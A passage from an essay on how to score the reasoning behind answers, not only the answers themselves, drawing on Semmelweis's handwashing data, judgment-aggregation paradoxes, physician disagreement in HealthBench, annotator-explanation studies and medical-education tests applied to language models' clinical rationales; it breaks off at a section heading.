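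The deaths, as Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran (2025), in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, report them, were as follows:

| Year | First Clinic (doctors) | Second Clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1846, before washing | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847, washing from mid-May | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 (0.9%) |
| 1848, washing all year | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

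The gap between the clinics disappeared, and this is the most persuasive evidence in these figures. The fall in First Clinic deaths is less persuasive by itself, because deaths in the Second Clinic also fell by two-thirds in 1847.

Few of Semmelweis's colleagues accepted his explanation. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, thought the traces of matter under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone. The obstetrician Charles Meigs asked why a contagion would harm only women who were pregnant or had just given birth. Ede Flórián Birly blamed infections of the bowel, and Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis in Vienna, blamed bad air. Yet according to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025), many of the European doctors who rejected the theory adopted the chlorine wash anyway. British doctors were already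 using it because they believed in contagion. So doctors in different cities used the same wash for incompatible reasons, and some had no settled reason.

The first published results also contained an error. They compared a death rate of 5.6% for the months before washing with 3.04% for the last seven months of 1847. Johann Klein, who ran the clinic, attributed the difference to natural variation. His objection had some basis, since monthly rates in 1841 had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%. But Semmelweis's table gives 912 births for February 1847, when the other months had about 300 each. Lynøe and colleagues think the true number was 312, which would raise the earlier rate to 7.8%. If so, washing cut the death rate by about 61%, rather than the 46% that doctors saw in the published figures.

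Semmelweis's own explanation was also partly wrong by modern standards. The chlorine worked because it killed bacteria, which didn't have to come from a corpse. In October 1847 a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus entered the clinic. The staff examined her first on each round and then washed with soap only, because she was not a corpse. Eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. Semmelweis widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients and required a chlorine wash between examinations as well. The 1848 rate of 1.3% came after that change.

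Lynøe and colleagues suggest that other doctors would probably have accepted Semmelweis's results if he had presented the chlorine wash as a "black box procedure", with no theory attached. This is plausible, since many adopted the wash while rejecting his theory. But it would not have persuaded Klein, who also doubted the numbers. And a doctor who knew only that washing after autopsies saved lives would have had no particular reason to wash after examining a woman with cancer. Both versions of Semmelweis's theory supported washing hands in chlorine, but staff needed the second to know when to do it.

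### Settling a verdict without its grounds

The doctors who washed their hands without accepting the theory had reached something like what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Sunstein wanted to explain how courts function when judges disagree about basic values. He argues that they agree on who wins the case, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Similarly, people can pass a law protecting endangered species even if some support it because they think humans have obligations to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

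Sunstein distinguishes this from two other kinds of incomplete agreement. People may share an abstract principle but disagree about cases, as when everyone condemns murder but not everyone thinks abortion is murder. They may also share a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but disagree about both the theory of equality behind it and whether it permits affirmative action. Sunstein is interested in how people who disagree on abstractions can agree on particulars, whereas the political philosopher John Rawls was more interested in the reverse. Sunstein's account therefore fits a grader with a known answer and a contested rationale much better.

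Sunstein argues that judges should often stop at the narrow explanation, for several reasons. They have many cases and little time. They also have to keep working together, and they show one another respect by not attacking deep commitments when the case doesn't require it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), his law review article on the same idea, adds that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

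Sunstein's judges almost always give reasons for their verdicts, and they usually share the low-level ones, so their agreement doesn't support outcome-only scoring. For the hip patient, a rubric based on this approach would require the swollen, painful calf, the fast pulse and the recent operation, together with the judgement that these make an embolism likely. It would leave open whether a normal D-dimer could ever outweigh that judgement, so a doctor who trusts the test and one who doesn't could both accept the rubric.

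The comparison with law has limits. Respect for a colleague's deepest commitments is a reason to leave a moral question open, but it is hardly a reason to leave open whether a blood test misses clots, since a large enough trial could answer that. Doctors do face time pressure, as judges do, and Sunstein's proviso that people should become more theoretical when they have to also applies to them. Doctors who disagree about the D-dimer can ignore their disagreement as long as they all order the scan, but they have to address it when a patient has a high estimated probability of embolism and a normal test result.

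### Why a majority vote can leave no reasons

When experts agree on an answer for different reasons, it is awkward to ask them for their reasons as a group. A test developer who wants a reference rationale may do this by convening a panel of experts, as medical educators do for some examinations, and keeping whatever reasons most of them endorse.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the basic problem in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell one of their cases, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. The second sees a breach but thinks the contract was invalid. The third accepts both points. If the court votes on liability,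 the defendant wins by two votes to one. If it votes on each point separately, both pass by two to one, and the defendant loses.

In another of their examples, three workers who own a company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. All three vote no. One thinks the device wouldn't work, one thinks the danger is slight, and one thinks the cost is too much to bear. Each disagrees with the other two's reasons, so majorities believe that the device would work, that the danger is serious and that the cost is bearable, even though everyone votes against buying it.

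Doctors can also recommend the same treatment for different reasons. Suppose a patient has headaches, a tremor and palpitations, and three doctors all recommend propranolol, which can prevent migraine, reduce essential tremor and control some fast heart rhythms. Each doctor thinks the patient has a different one of these conditions, badly enough to justify the drug on its own, and doesn't have the other two.

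| Doctor | Treat migraine? | Treat tremor? | Treat heart rhythm? | Propranolol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Each doctor's view is consistent, but the majority's views are not. The panel recommends the drug unanimously and rejects every reason for it by two votes to one. A reference rationale that kept only what most of the panel endorsed would be empty, leaving a grader nothing to compare a model's rationale with. Worse, if graders used the panel's votes as a rubric, a model that gave Doctor A's reasoning word for word would lose marks for it.

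Suppose three doctors each pick one of three possible reasons, independently and with each reason equally likely. They will all pick different reasons in 6 of the 27 possible combinations, or 22% of the time. With five possible reasons, the figure is 48%. This should happen less often on real panels, because some reasons are more popular than others and a doctor can hold more than one. Still, the figures suggest that an empty reference rationale would not be very rare on a small panel.

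Nor can a cleverer voting rule remove the problem altogether. As Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, recounts, Philip Pettit extended the courtroom paradox to other groups, and he and Christian List then turned it into an impossibility theorem, the first of many. It applies to any group that must judge at least two separate propositions and also whether both are true together. The theorem shows that no procedure can meet all of these demands:

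- It works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides every proposition from the members' votes on that proposition, and by the same rule each time.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

If the panel decides the recommendation by voting on the reasons, it withholds a drug that every member wants to prescribe. Voting only on the recommendation leaves it with no rationale to publish. It could vote on the statement "the patient has at least one of these three conditions", which all three doctors accept, but no doctor would offer that as an explanation, and a model that wrote it would seem to be avoiding the question.

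A better option is for the panel to keep each doctor's complete rationale in a set of accepted rationales instead of merging their reasons. Each rationale will be coherent because one person holds it. The panel still has to decide which rationales to accept. If it votes on whether each one is correct, it will again reject all three, so it needs a different test, such as whether a competent doctor could defend the rationale. Doctor B may think the headaches are too mild to treat and still find Doctor A's reasoning defensible. A lenient panel would accept some mistakes this way, so the method's value depends on how much of the disagreement between doctors is reasonable and how much is error.

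### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence on disagreement comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians and models grade answers to health questions. A grader reads a conversation and a model's response, and marks whether the response meets one criterion. Graders judge the whole response, and a physician might fail one for giving bad advice, leaving out a warning or not asking a question, so the results are only indirect evidence about rationales.

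Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the marks and the physician for only 2.4%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

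If physicians disagreed mainly because some were strict and others lenient, the physician share of the variance would be much larger, and a test developer could correct for it. Because the statistical model has no term for the individual case, the remaining 81.8% combines disagreement with ordinary differences in quality, where both physicians agree that one response meets the criterion and another doesn't. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the disagreement alone. If two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, disagreement within cases contributes a variance of 0.22 ÷ 2, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore still makes up about 60% of the variance.

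Disagreement among physicians is also hard to predict. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. A statistical model that used features such as response length identified disputed cases only slightly better than chance (0.58, where 0.5 is chance), and models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

The most useful result concerns missing information. A separate group process among physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

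| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of conversations with missing information and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement (the disputed share divided by the undisputed share) were therefore 0.39 and 0.15, a ratio of about 2.55. Ambiguity in the medicine itself made no detectable difference. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better-specified cases could reduce disagreement. In a second set of labels, which supports this conclusion, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of the cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of those that had it.

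This is a good reason to fill in the gaps in a test case before blaming the graders. Filling them in won't settle most disputes, though, since the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The result for medical ambiguity probably covers only judgements of how well a response handled uncertainty, because the three groups' combined disagreement rate of 19.2% is exactly the rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench's "hedging" criteria. Two doctors can agree that a model was right to call the evidence unsettled and still differ on what the evidence shows, so the odds ratio of 1.01 for medical ambiguity gives little assurance that they would accept each other's rationales.

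The data have two more gaps. Exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases, so most disputes are ties and we can't tell which view was unusual. No physician marked the same case twice, so we also can't tell whether a dispute reflects a lasting difference of opinion or a one-time mistake.

### Asking people to judge each other's reasons

Researchers who study language have a procedure that helps with both gaps. They use it for natural language inference, a task in which a person reads two statements and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). People often disagree about the label, and for a long time dataset builders treated this disagreement as noise. More recently, researchers have treated much of it as legitimate variation, so they need a way to tell that variation from mistakes.

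In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of statements and explain each label in one sentence, which gave 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations again, including their own, with names removed. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements in total. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

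In one easily spotted error, an annotator labelled a pair of statements as entailment, explaining that both "suggest that the speaker does not understand". The first statement was about people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there. The explanation has nothing to do with Jesuits, and all four people rejected it, including the annotator who wrote it.

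Overall, annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. By the strict definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Much of the variation remained without them, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair. Agreement on the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own mistakes, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the explanations that peers accepted. The last figure is less impressive than it seems, because discarding explanations that peers reject is bound to raise agreement among the rest.

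The definition of error also has a weakness. In another pair, the first statement said a newspaper's price might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said it could be as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later took it back, so the label counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the explanation acceptable. Under this rule, someone who never reconsiders can't commit an error. Repeat judgements are still very valuable because, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out using the same data, they make it possible to estimate how difficult an item is and how individual annotators consistently differ.

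### The same label for different reasons

Most of this work concerns people who choose different labels. Medical cases with a known answer are closer to what Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, call within-label variation, where people choose the same label for different reasons. They collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 pairs of statements. In one pair, the first speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the second statement is "I'm so sick of summer". Two people called this a contradiction, and neither explanation was a mistake, though the two had no steps in common. One person assumed that both statements were about the same season, so winter contradicted summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

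Jiang and colleagues found 16 clear instances of people choosing the same label for different reasons, about 13% of their pairs. They also found six responses from people who had misread the text, and in all six the label differed from everyone else's. In this small sample, then, comparing labels would have revealed the misreadings but not the differences in reasoning.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, measured the same thing more systematically. They sorted the explanations from both datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that the text doesn't mention something, or drawing on knowledge of the world. When four annotators all chose the same label, two of their explanations were of the same kind 76% of the time in the VariErr data and 62% of the time in Jiang and colleagues' data, so 24% and 38% of the comparisons showed different kinds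 of reasoning. These shares are higher than 13% partly because Hong and colleagues compared pairs of explanations, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted only statement pairs with very different explanations. In this task, people who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label, but the reverse held less often.

A person can also change their reasons without changing their answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same five people judged each statement twice, first against a written description of a scene and then against the photograph. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 391 pairs the person gave the same label both times, and in 157 of those (40%) the reasons were different. New evidence should sometimes change people's reasons, so this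 doesn't indicate confusion, but it does mean that a stable answer is poor evidence of a stable rationale.

These percentages can't be assumed to hold in medicine. The VariErr annotators were mostly master's students, the items were chosen because people disagreed about them, and judging a sentence about winter takes much less background knowledge than assessing a patient with a swollen leg. The procedure would work well in medicine, though. Doctors could write rationales for an answer they all accept and, some weeks later, judge the anonymized rationales, including their own.

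If Doctor A rereads the argument for treating migraine and no longer believes it, the panel has found an error. If A stands by it and the other two call it defensible, it is an accepted way to reach the answer. It is harder to judge a doctor who stands by a rationale that nearly all the others reject. Weber-Genzel and colleagues would not count the rationale as an error, but it would fail a vote among peers. Semmelweis was in that position in 1848, when his clinic had its lowest death rate in years but most of his profession thought his theory absurd.

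## What medical education learned from scoring reasoning

Medical schools began trying to score students' reasoning in the 1960s and have used several methods since. Each method required examiners to decide what good reasoning looks like.

### Points for every action

An early method was the patient management problem, a simulated case on paper. Candidates read about a patient's complaint, chose what to ask, examine or order, and worked their way to a solution. Examiners scored every action and treated the total as a measure of reasoning ability.

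*Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) describes some unexpected results of scoring reasoning. One was that experts took different routes through the same case and gave different credit for each decision. In a problem based on the hip patient, one expert might give two points for calculating a Wells score, while another, who trusts clinical judgement, might give none. Both would order the scan, but a candidate's total would depend on which expert wrote the answer key.

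The scoring could also favour thoroughness over skill. Suppose a problem includes 20 useful actions worth a point each, and a specialist needs only 8 of them to reach the diagnosis. A student who does all 20 beats the specialist by 12 points. Examiners found that experienced doctors sometimes scored no better than trainees because they were less exhaustive. Deducting points for unnecessary actions helps only if experts agree which ones are unnecessary.

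### How little one case predicts the next

The other surprise was that a candidate's scores on different problems correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scores on one problem therefore accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in scores on another. Educators call this case specificity, or content specificity. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that clinical reasoning can't be measured as a general ability separate from knowledge of the particular problem.

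The correlation may have been low partly because the experts disagreed about the credits, which made the scores noisy. But even if half the variance in every score were noise, the underlying correlation would still be only 0.2 to 0.4.

Case specificity has an awkward practical consequence. If *r* is the average correlation between cases and *k* is the number of cases in the examination, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the total score:

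reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target for important examinations, examiners need 16 cases if the correlation between scores on different cases is 0.2, and 36 if it is 0.1. If each case takes half an hour, a three-hour examination has room for six, and at a correlation of 0.1 its reliability is 0.4. If each case takes five minutes, the same examination has room for 36, and at the same correlation its reliability is 0.8.

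This is the main reason examiners turned to shorter formats such as key-feature questions, in which candidates earn points only for the few choices that decide how a case turns out. For the hip patient, they might earn credit for suspecting an embolism, ordering the scan without a D-dimer test, and starting anticoagulants if the scan has to wait. Taking the patient's temperature would earn nothing, even though it was sensible, so the student who does everything no longer outscores the specialist who needs only eight actions.

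The drawback of the shorter formats was that examiners mostly stopped scoring the reasoning. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth acknowledge that these formats seemed to test the decision at the end of the reasoning process, and that a good measure of the process itself "remained a Holy Grail".

Because of case specificity, a model's rationales for five cases may be a poor guide to its reasoning on a sixth. The correlation between scores on different cases may be higher or lower for models than for medical students, since the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for students. An evaluator can calculate this correlation from any set of marked rationales, and should do so before deciding how many cases to use.

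### Few good decisions, many good reasons

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth also discuss a more fundamental reason that decisions are easier to score, which they credit to Durning and colleagues. A clinical decision typically has one or a few defensible answers. Reasoning is less predictable, and several lines of thought may be good depending on the situation. Examiners can therefore write the answer key for a decision in advance, but they need a person to judge the reasoning as it happens.

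This distinction is broadly right but has exceptions. Some steps in a rationale have only one correct answer, such as adding up the hip patient's Wells points. Some decisions are also open to dispute, as when a doctor who follows the YEARS rule orders a blood test before the scan. A grader could reasonably use a fixed key for the arithmetic and the facts of the case, and leave the choice between defensible approaches to human judgement.

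Judging reasoning in person is hard because the assessor has to observe and score at the same time. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth doubt that more elaborate rubrics can solve this problem when assessing doctors at work. It is much less of a problem with a language model, because the rationale is already in writing. Several experts can read it at their own pace and reread it later.

### Scoring what doctors said they were thinking

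Other researchers tried to score people's reasoning by asking them to explain it. Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies used*, gave eight diagnostic questions to 20 gastroenterologists and 20 final-year medical students. They gave half the questions five options and the other half more than ten, to test whether a longer list changed how people reasoned. They found no sign that it did.

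After answering all eight questions, each person explained aloud how they had reached each diagnosis. Two judges then gave the explanation a process score from 1 to 3:

| Main strategy | Process score | Specialists' answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition: going directly to one diagnosis and barely considering the rest | 3 | 84 (52.5%) | 37 (23.1%) |
| Scheme: sorting the possible causes into groups and narrowing them down | 2 | 66 (41.3%) | 54 (33.8%) |
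| Hypothetico-deductive: checking the listed diagnoses one by one | 1 | 10 (6.3%) | 69 (43.1%) |

The judges' initial scores correlated at 0.84, and they disagreed mostly about people who had mixed two strategies. Coderre and colleagues report that specialists had about three times the odds of using one of the two higher-scoring strategies. This seems to be a mistake, because their counts give odds of 15 to 1 for the specialists and 1.3 to 1 for the students, a ratio of about 11. The 2.69 in their results is probably the logarithm of the odds ratio, since the same column contains negative numbers and an odds ratio can't be negative.

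The scale separates specialists from students very well, but that doesn't establish that it measures good reasoning. Earlier research had found that experts often solve problems by pattern recognition, and the researchers gave that strategy the highest score. They planned to treat higher scores among experts as evidence that the scale was valid, which is at least partly circular.

The process score also did not depend on whether the diagnosis was right. A student who jumped to the wrong disease could get a 3, while a specialist who carefully excluded every alternative would get a 1. Rao and colleagues criticised language models for settling on one answer without keeping others open, which earns top marks here.

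The ranking has some merit. A doctor who recognises a disease at once has usually seen it many times, and checking options one by one may be a sign of not knowing the topic well. The students checked options one by one in 27 of their 40 answers about chronic diarrhoea, the hardest topic, but in only 12 of 40 about difficulty swallowing. But this means the score partly measures how familiar a case is. On one question about nausea and vomiting, 15 of the 20 students used pattern recognition, as many as the specialists.

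The judges also could not tell whether people's explanations were accurate memories or tidy reconstructions, because people gave them only after answering all the questions. The same doubt applies to a model that answers first and explains afterwards.

Graders who used this scale on language models would give the lowest mark to a chain of thought that worked through the options one at a time, even if the reasoning was sound, and might give the highest to a diagnosis followed only by a confident sentence.

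### The script concordance test

The script concordance test is a compromise between scoring decisions and scoring explanations. It is named after "scripts", the organised knowledge of diseases that doctors build through experience. Each question gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds a new finding. Candidates mark how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, typically on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

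There is no single correct answer. The examiners put the same question to a panel of experts and use the votes as the key:

credit for an option = experts who chose it ÷ experts who chose the most popular option

Suppose the case is the hip patient, the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism and the new finding is a normal D-dimer. On a panel of 15 doctors, 9 choose −1, 4 choose −2 and 2 choose 0. A candidate gets 9 ÷ 9 = 1 point for −1, 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 for −2, 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 for 0 and nothing for the positive options. The two doctors who chose 0 may think, like the author of the judgement rationale, that a normal D-dimer means little in a patient at such high risk. A candidate who gives their answer gets some credit even though most of the panel disagrees.

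Patient management problems required experts to agree on the credit for each choice, whereas this formula uses their differing answers to set the credit. Elvén, Hochwälder and colleagues (2018) used it with a panel of 14 experts to score parts of a test for physiotherapists in *Criterion scores, construct validity and reliability of a web-based instrument*. They kept every expert's answer, including uncommon ones, because experienced professionals often differ on complex problems and more than one solution may be acceptable.

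The test still uses outcome-only scoring, but applies it to an intermediate step and with a more lenient scoring key. A candidate who chooses −1 because they misunderstand D-dimer gets the same full point as one who understands it, because the test doesn't score the rationale.

### The critique and the replies

Lineberry and colleagues published a well-known critique of the method in 2013. As van der Vleuten and Schuwirth summarise it, the questions call for judgements that may reasonably differ, but the scoring rewards candidates for agreeing with the majority.

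The formula can produce odd results, as in an example that Elvén and colleagues use to explain it. Ten experts choose +2, three choose −1 and one chooses 0, so those answers earn credits of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. A candidate who chooses +1 gets nothing because no expert picked it, although it is closer to the majority view than −1 or 0. Someone who thinks the finding counts against the hypothesis therefore scores higher than someone who thinks it counts slightly in favour.

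Doctors who hold the same belief can also vote differently. Two doctors may both think that a normal D-dimer lowers the probability of an embolism from 80% to about 4%. If one calls that "less likely" and the other "much less likely", they get different scores.

A candidate gets 100% by choosing the panel's most popular answer to every question, even though perhaps no panel member would endorse that combination of answers. The propranolol panel had a similar problem, because its majority views didn't fit together. A doctor with a consistent minority view loses marks on every question where that view matters.

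The main reply to such criticism is that experts really do disagree, and that a test without disputed questions would no longer measure judgement under uncertainty. This is a good reason to give credit to minority views but not to mistakes, and the formula gives credit to both. When 12 of Elvén and colleagues' 14 experts retook the test, on average about three and a half weeks later, their scores on one of its four parts were not stable enough. Some votes in the original key may have been slips that the experts would not repeat.

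Another response is to go back to one correct answer, as the Clinical Data Interpretation test does with script concordance questions. Covin, Longo and colleagues (2020) gave this test to 234 medical students in *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*. Accepting only one answer removes the strange partial credits, but also the tolerance of disagreement that made the format attractive.

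Examiners would do better to ask the panel for repeat judgements, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with their annotators, which would let them drop slips and keep the considered minority views. They would still need a fairly large panel. If 13% of all experts hold a view, a random panel of 15 has about a 12% chance of including none of them, and a candidate with that view would then get no credit.

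### Language models take the test

McCoy and colleagues published a script concordance benchmark for language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, it has 750 questions from ten international datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. The human results came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully trained attending physicians.

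*Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the PcMED Project's summary of the published version, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

A score of 67.8% is better than it looks, because experts don't get 100% either. In the D-dimer example, marking each panel member's answer against the votes of the other 14 gives an average credit of 0.70. The models still did worse than attending physicians on the same questions.

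The models chose the extreme options too often, and they often failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. McCoy told The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, that about 30% of the questions contained irrelevant details, which the models treated as significant 90% of the time (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*). If that rate held for o3, these questions could account for up to 27 of the 32 percentage points it lost, though the true figure would be lower because some wrong answers get partial credit.

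Those two faults are not equally serious. A model that marks +2 where doctors mark +1 may only be using the scale differently. Researchers could test how much this matters by changing every +2 to +1 and every −2 to −1 and rescoring the answers. That change would not correct a model that rates an irrelevant finding as supporting a diagnosis, which is an error about the case itself.

The formula also makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose "no change" is the top answer on 30% of the questions and earns 0.22 on the rest, as in the D-dimer example. A candidate who chose it every time, without reading the cases, would score about 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored only six points more. Publishing the score for this strategy alongside the models' results would be useful.

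PcMED Project's summary suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step might make them less flexible when a case is uncertain. That could explain why o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o, which has no such training, but not why o3, also a reasoning model, came first. Comparing models from different companies also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) have since included the 750 questions in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 benchmarks, and tested 61 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini ranked first on the half of the collection that has fixed answers. That ranking is a weighted average of how often each model beats the others on each benchmark, and the script concordance questions carry only about a twentieth of the weight, so a model could rank first and still be poor at recognising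 irrelevant findings. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, warns that a system may master multiple-choice questions and still do badly on the script concordance questions.

Some educators have also used models to set the scoring key. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 script concordance questions, six language models replaced the expert panel, and 25 second-year medical students took the test. This is much cheaper than recruiting specialists. But if the six models share a tendency to choose extreme answers, students will score higher for choosing them too. Testing another model against such a key would mostly measure how closely that model resembles the first six.

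### Tests of reasoning that disagree with one another

If several tests measure clinical reasoning, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Covin and colleagues checked this by scoring students' clinical notes in three ways and comparing the results with scores on the Clinical Data Interpretation test. One method used a checklist of 24 reasoning tasks, such as considering alternative diagnoses, and gave a point each time a student performed a task, including repeats.

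Two graders agreed almost perfectly (0.98) when using this checklist, but its scores correlated at only 0.17 with the Clinical Data Interpretation test. Scores from a rubric for students' summary statements correlated with the test at only 0.11. The checklist scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores from a rubric for whole notes, but that comparison included only 16 students' notes. Graders also used both methods on the same notes, so longer notes may simply have earned more points on both.

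Covin and colleagues suggest that the methods measure different parts of clinical reasoning. They may be right, since people use the term loosely. Gordon and colleagues cite a study that found 110 different terms for clinical reasoning, and mention that surgeons have assessed "judgment" by measuring how much force a trainee applies to tissue. But case specificity could also explain much of the result. Each note covered a single case, and if performance on one case barely predicts performance on the next, a note's score won't predict the result of a 72-question test very well, even if both measure the same thing.

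Whether a language model outscores physicians can depend on the test. In a 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, listed in a supplementary table to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% for management reasoning and physicians scored 34%. On McCoy and colleagues' questions, o1-preview, an early version of the same model, did worse than attending physicians.

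Part of the 55-point gap may come from how Brodeur and colleagues scored the answers. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, points out that a rubric rewards listing everything if it adds points for each good recommendation and deducts none for unnecessary ones. It also notes that five of the study's six experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier publications, who had answered different cases and been scored by different graders.

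Patient management problems had the same scoring problem. A model can write twenty recommendations in a few seconds, while a busy doctor may write only the four that matter. The model may still be better at managing patients, and 55 points is a large gap for length alone to explain. Researchers could test how much length contributes to the gap by limiting the doctors and the model to the same number of recommendations, so that both have to choose.

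## Methods for scoring a model's rationale

There are three main ways to score a written rationale. A grader can compare it with an expert's rationale, score it on a rubric that suits any case, or mark each step as right or wrong. All three require someone to decide what deserves credit, which medical examiners found difficult.

### Comparing a rationale with an expert's

The easiest way to compare a rationale with a reference is to count the words they share. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, designed to check machine translations and summaries against human ones, can be used for this. Word overlap can miss a contradiction, since "the D-dimer was high" and "the D-dimer was not high" share almost every word. It can also miss agreement when two doctors make the same point in almost entirely different words.

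In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare reasoning steps instead of words. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Two physicians listed the separate reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreements.

A second language model then acts as the grader. It sees the question, the whole rationale under test and one step from the reference, and answers yes or no: does the rationale support this step? It repeats this for every step in the reference, and the score is the share of yes answers:

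score = reference steps that the rationale supports ÷ all reference steps

The rationale doesn't have to follow the expert's order or divide the argument in the same places. A model's overall score is its average across the 500 questions.

An example from Zhou and colleagues' preprint concerns a man in hospital after a stroke. A week into his stay he develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray, and the question asks which microbe is the most likely cause. The answer key says *Staphylococcus aureus*, but Llama-3.3-70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The reference has three steps:

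1. The fever and the blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
2. Pneumonia that begins a week after admission probably came from the hospital.
3. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early-onset hospital pneumonia in patients who are not on a ventilator.

Llama's rationale contains the first two of the three steps, so it scores 2/3 for reasoning and 0 for the answer. The rationale wrongly calls a white cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", when it is within the normal adult range. This error doesn't lower the score, because the grader checks only whether the expert's steps are present.

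The third step of the reference is also open to dispute. Doctors usually call hospital pneumonia early-onset only if it begins in the first four days or so, and this patient had been in the hospital for a week. An expert could accept *Staphylococcus aureus* as the answer but reject this reason for it.

Zhou and colleagues also report the opposite case, in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. They think such mismatches explain why models rank so differently on reasoning and accuracy. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%. MedGemma-27B, a small model from Google, answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly but had the highest reasoning score from human experts, at 0.759.

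The model ranked as the best reasoner of the twelve gets three questions in five wrong, which makes the ranking hard to believe. The scoring formula may be partly responsible. It gives credit for each reference step that appears in a rationale and deducts nothing for other content, so a long rationale has more chances to score. A model could discuss every option in detail, cover all the expert's steps, and then choose the wrong answer. For the hip patient, a rationale with the full Wells calculation could get full marks even if it also invented a blood test.

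### How closely the model grader matches experts

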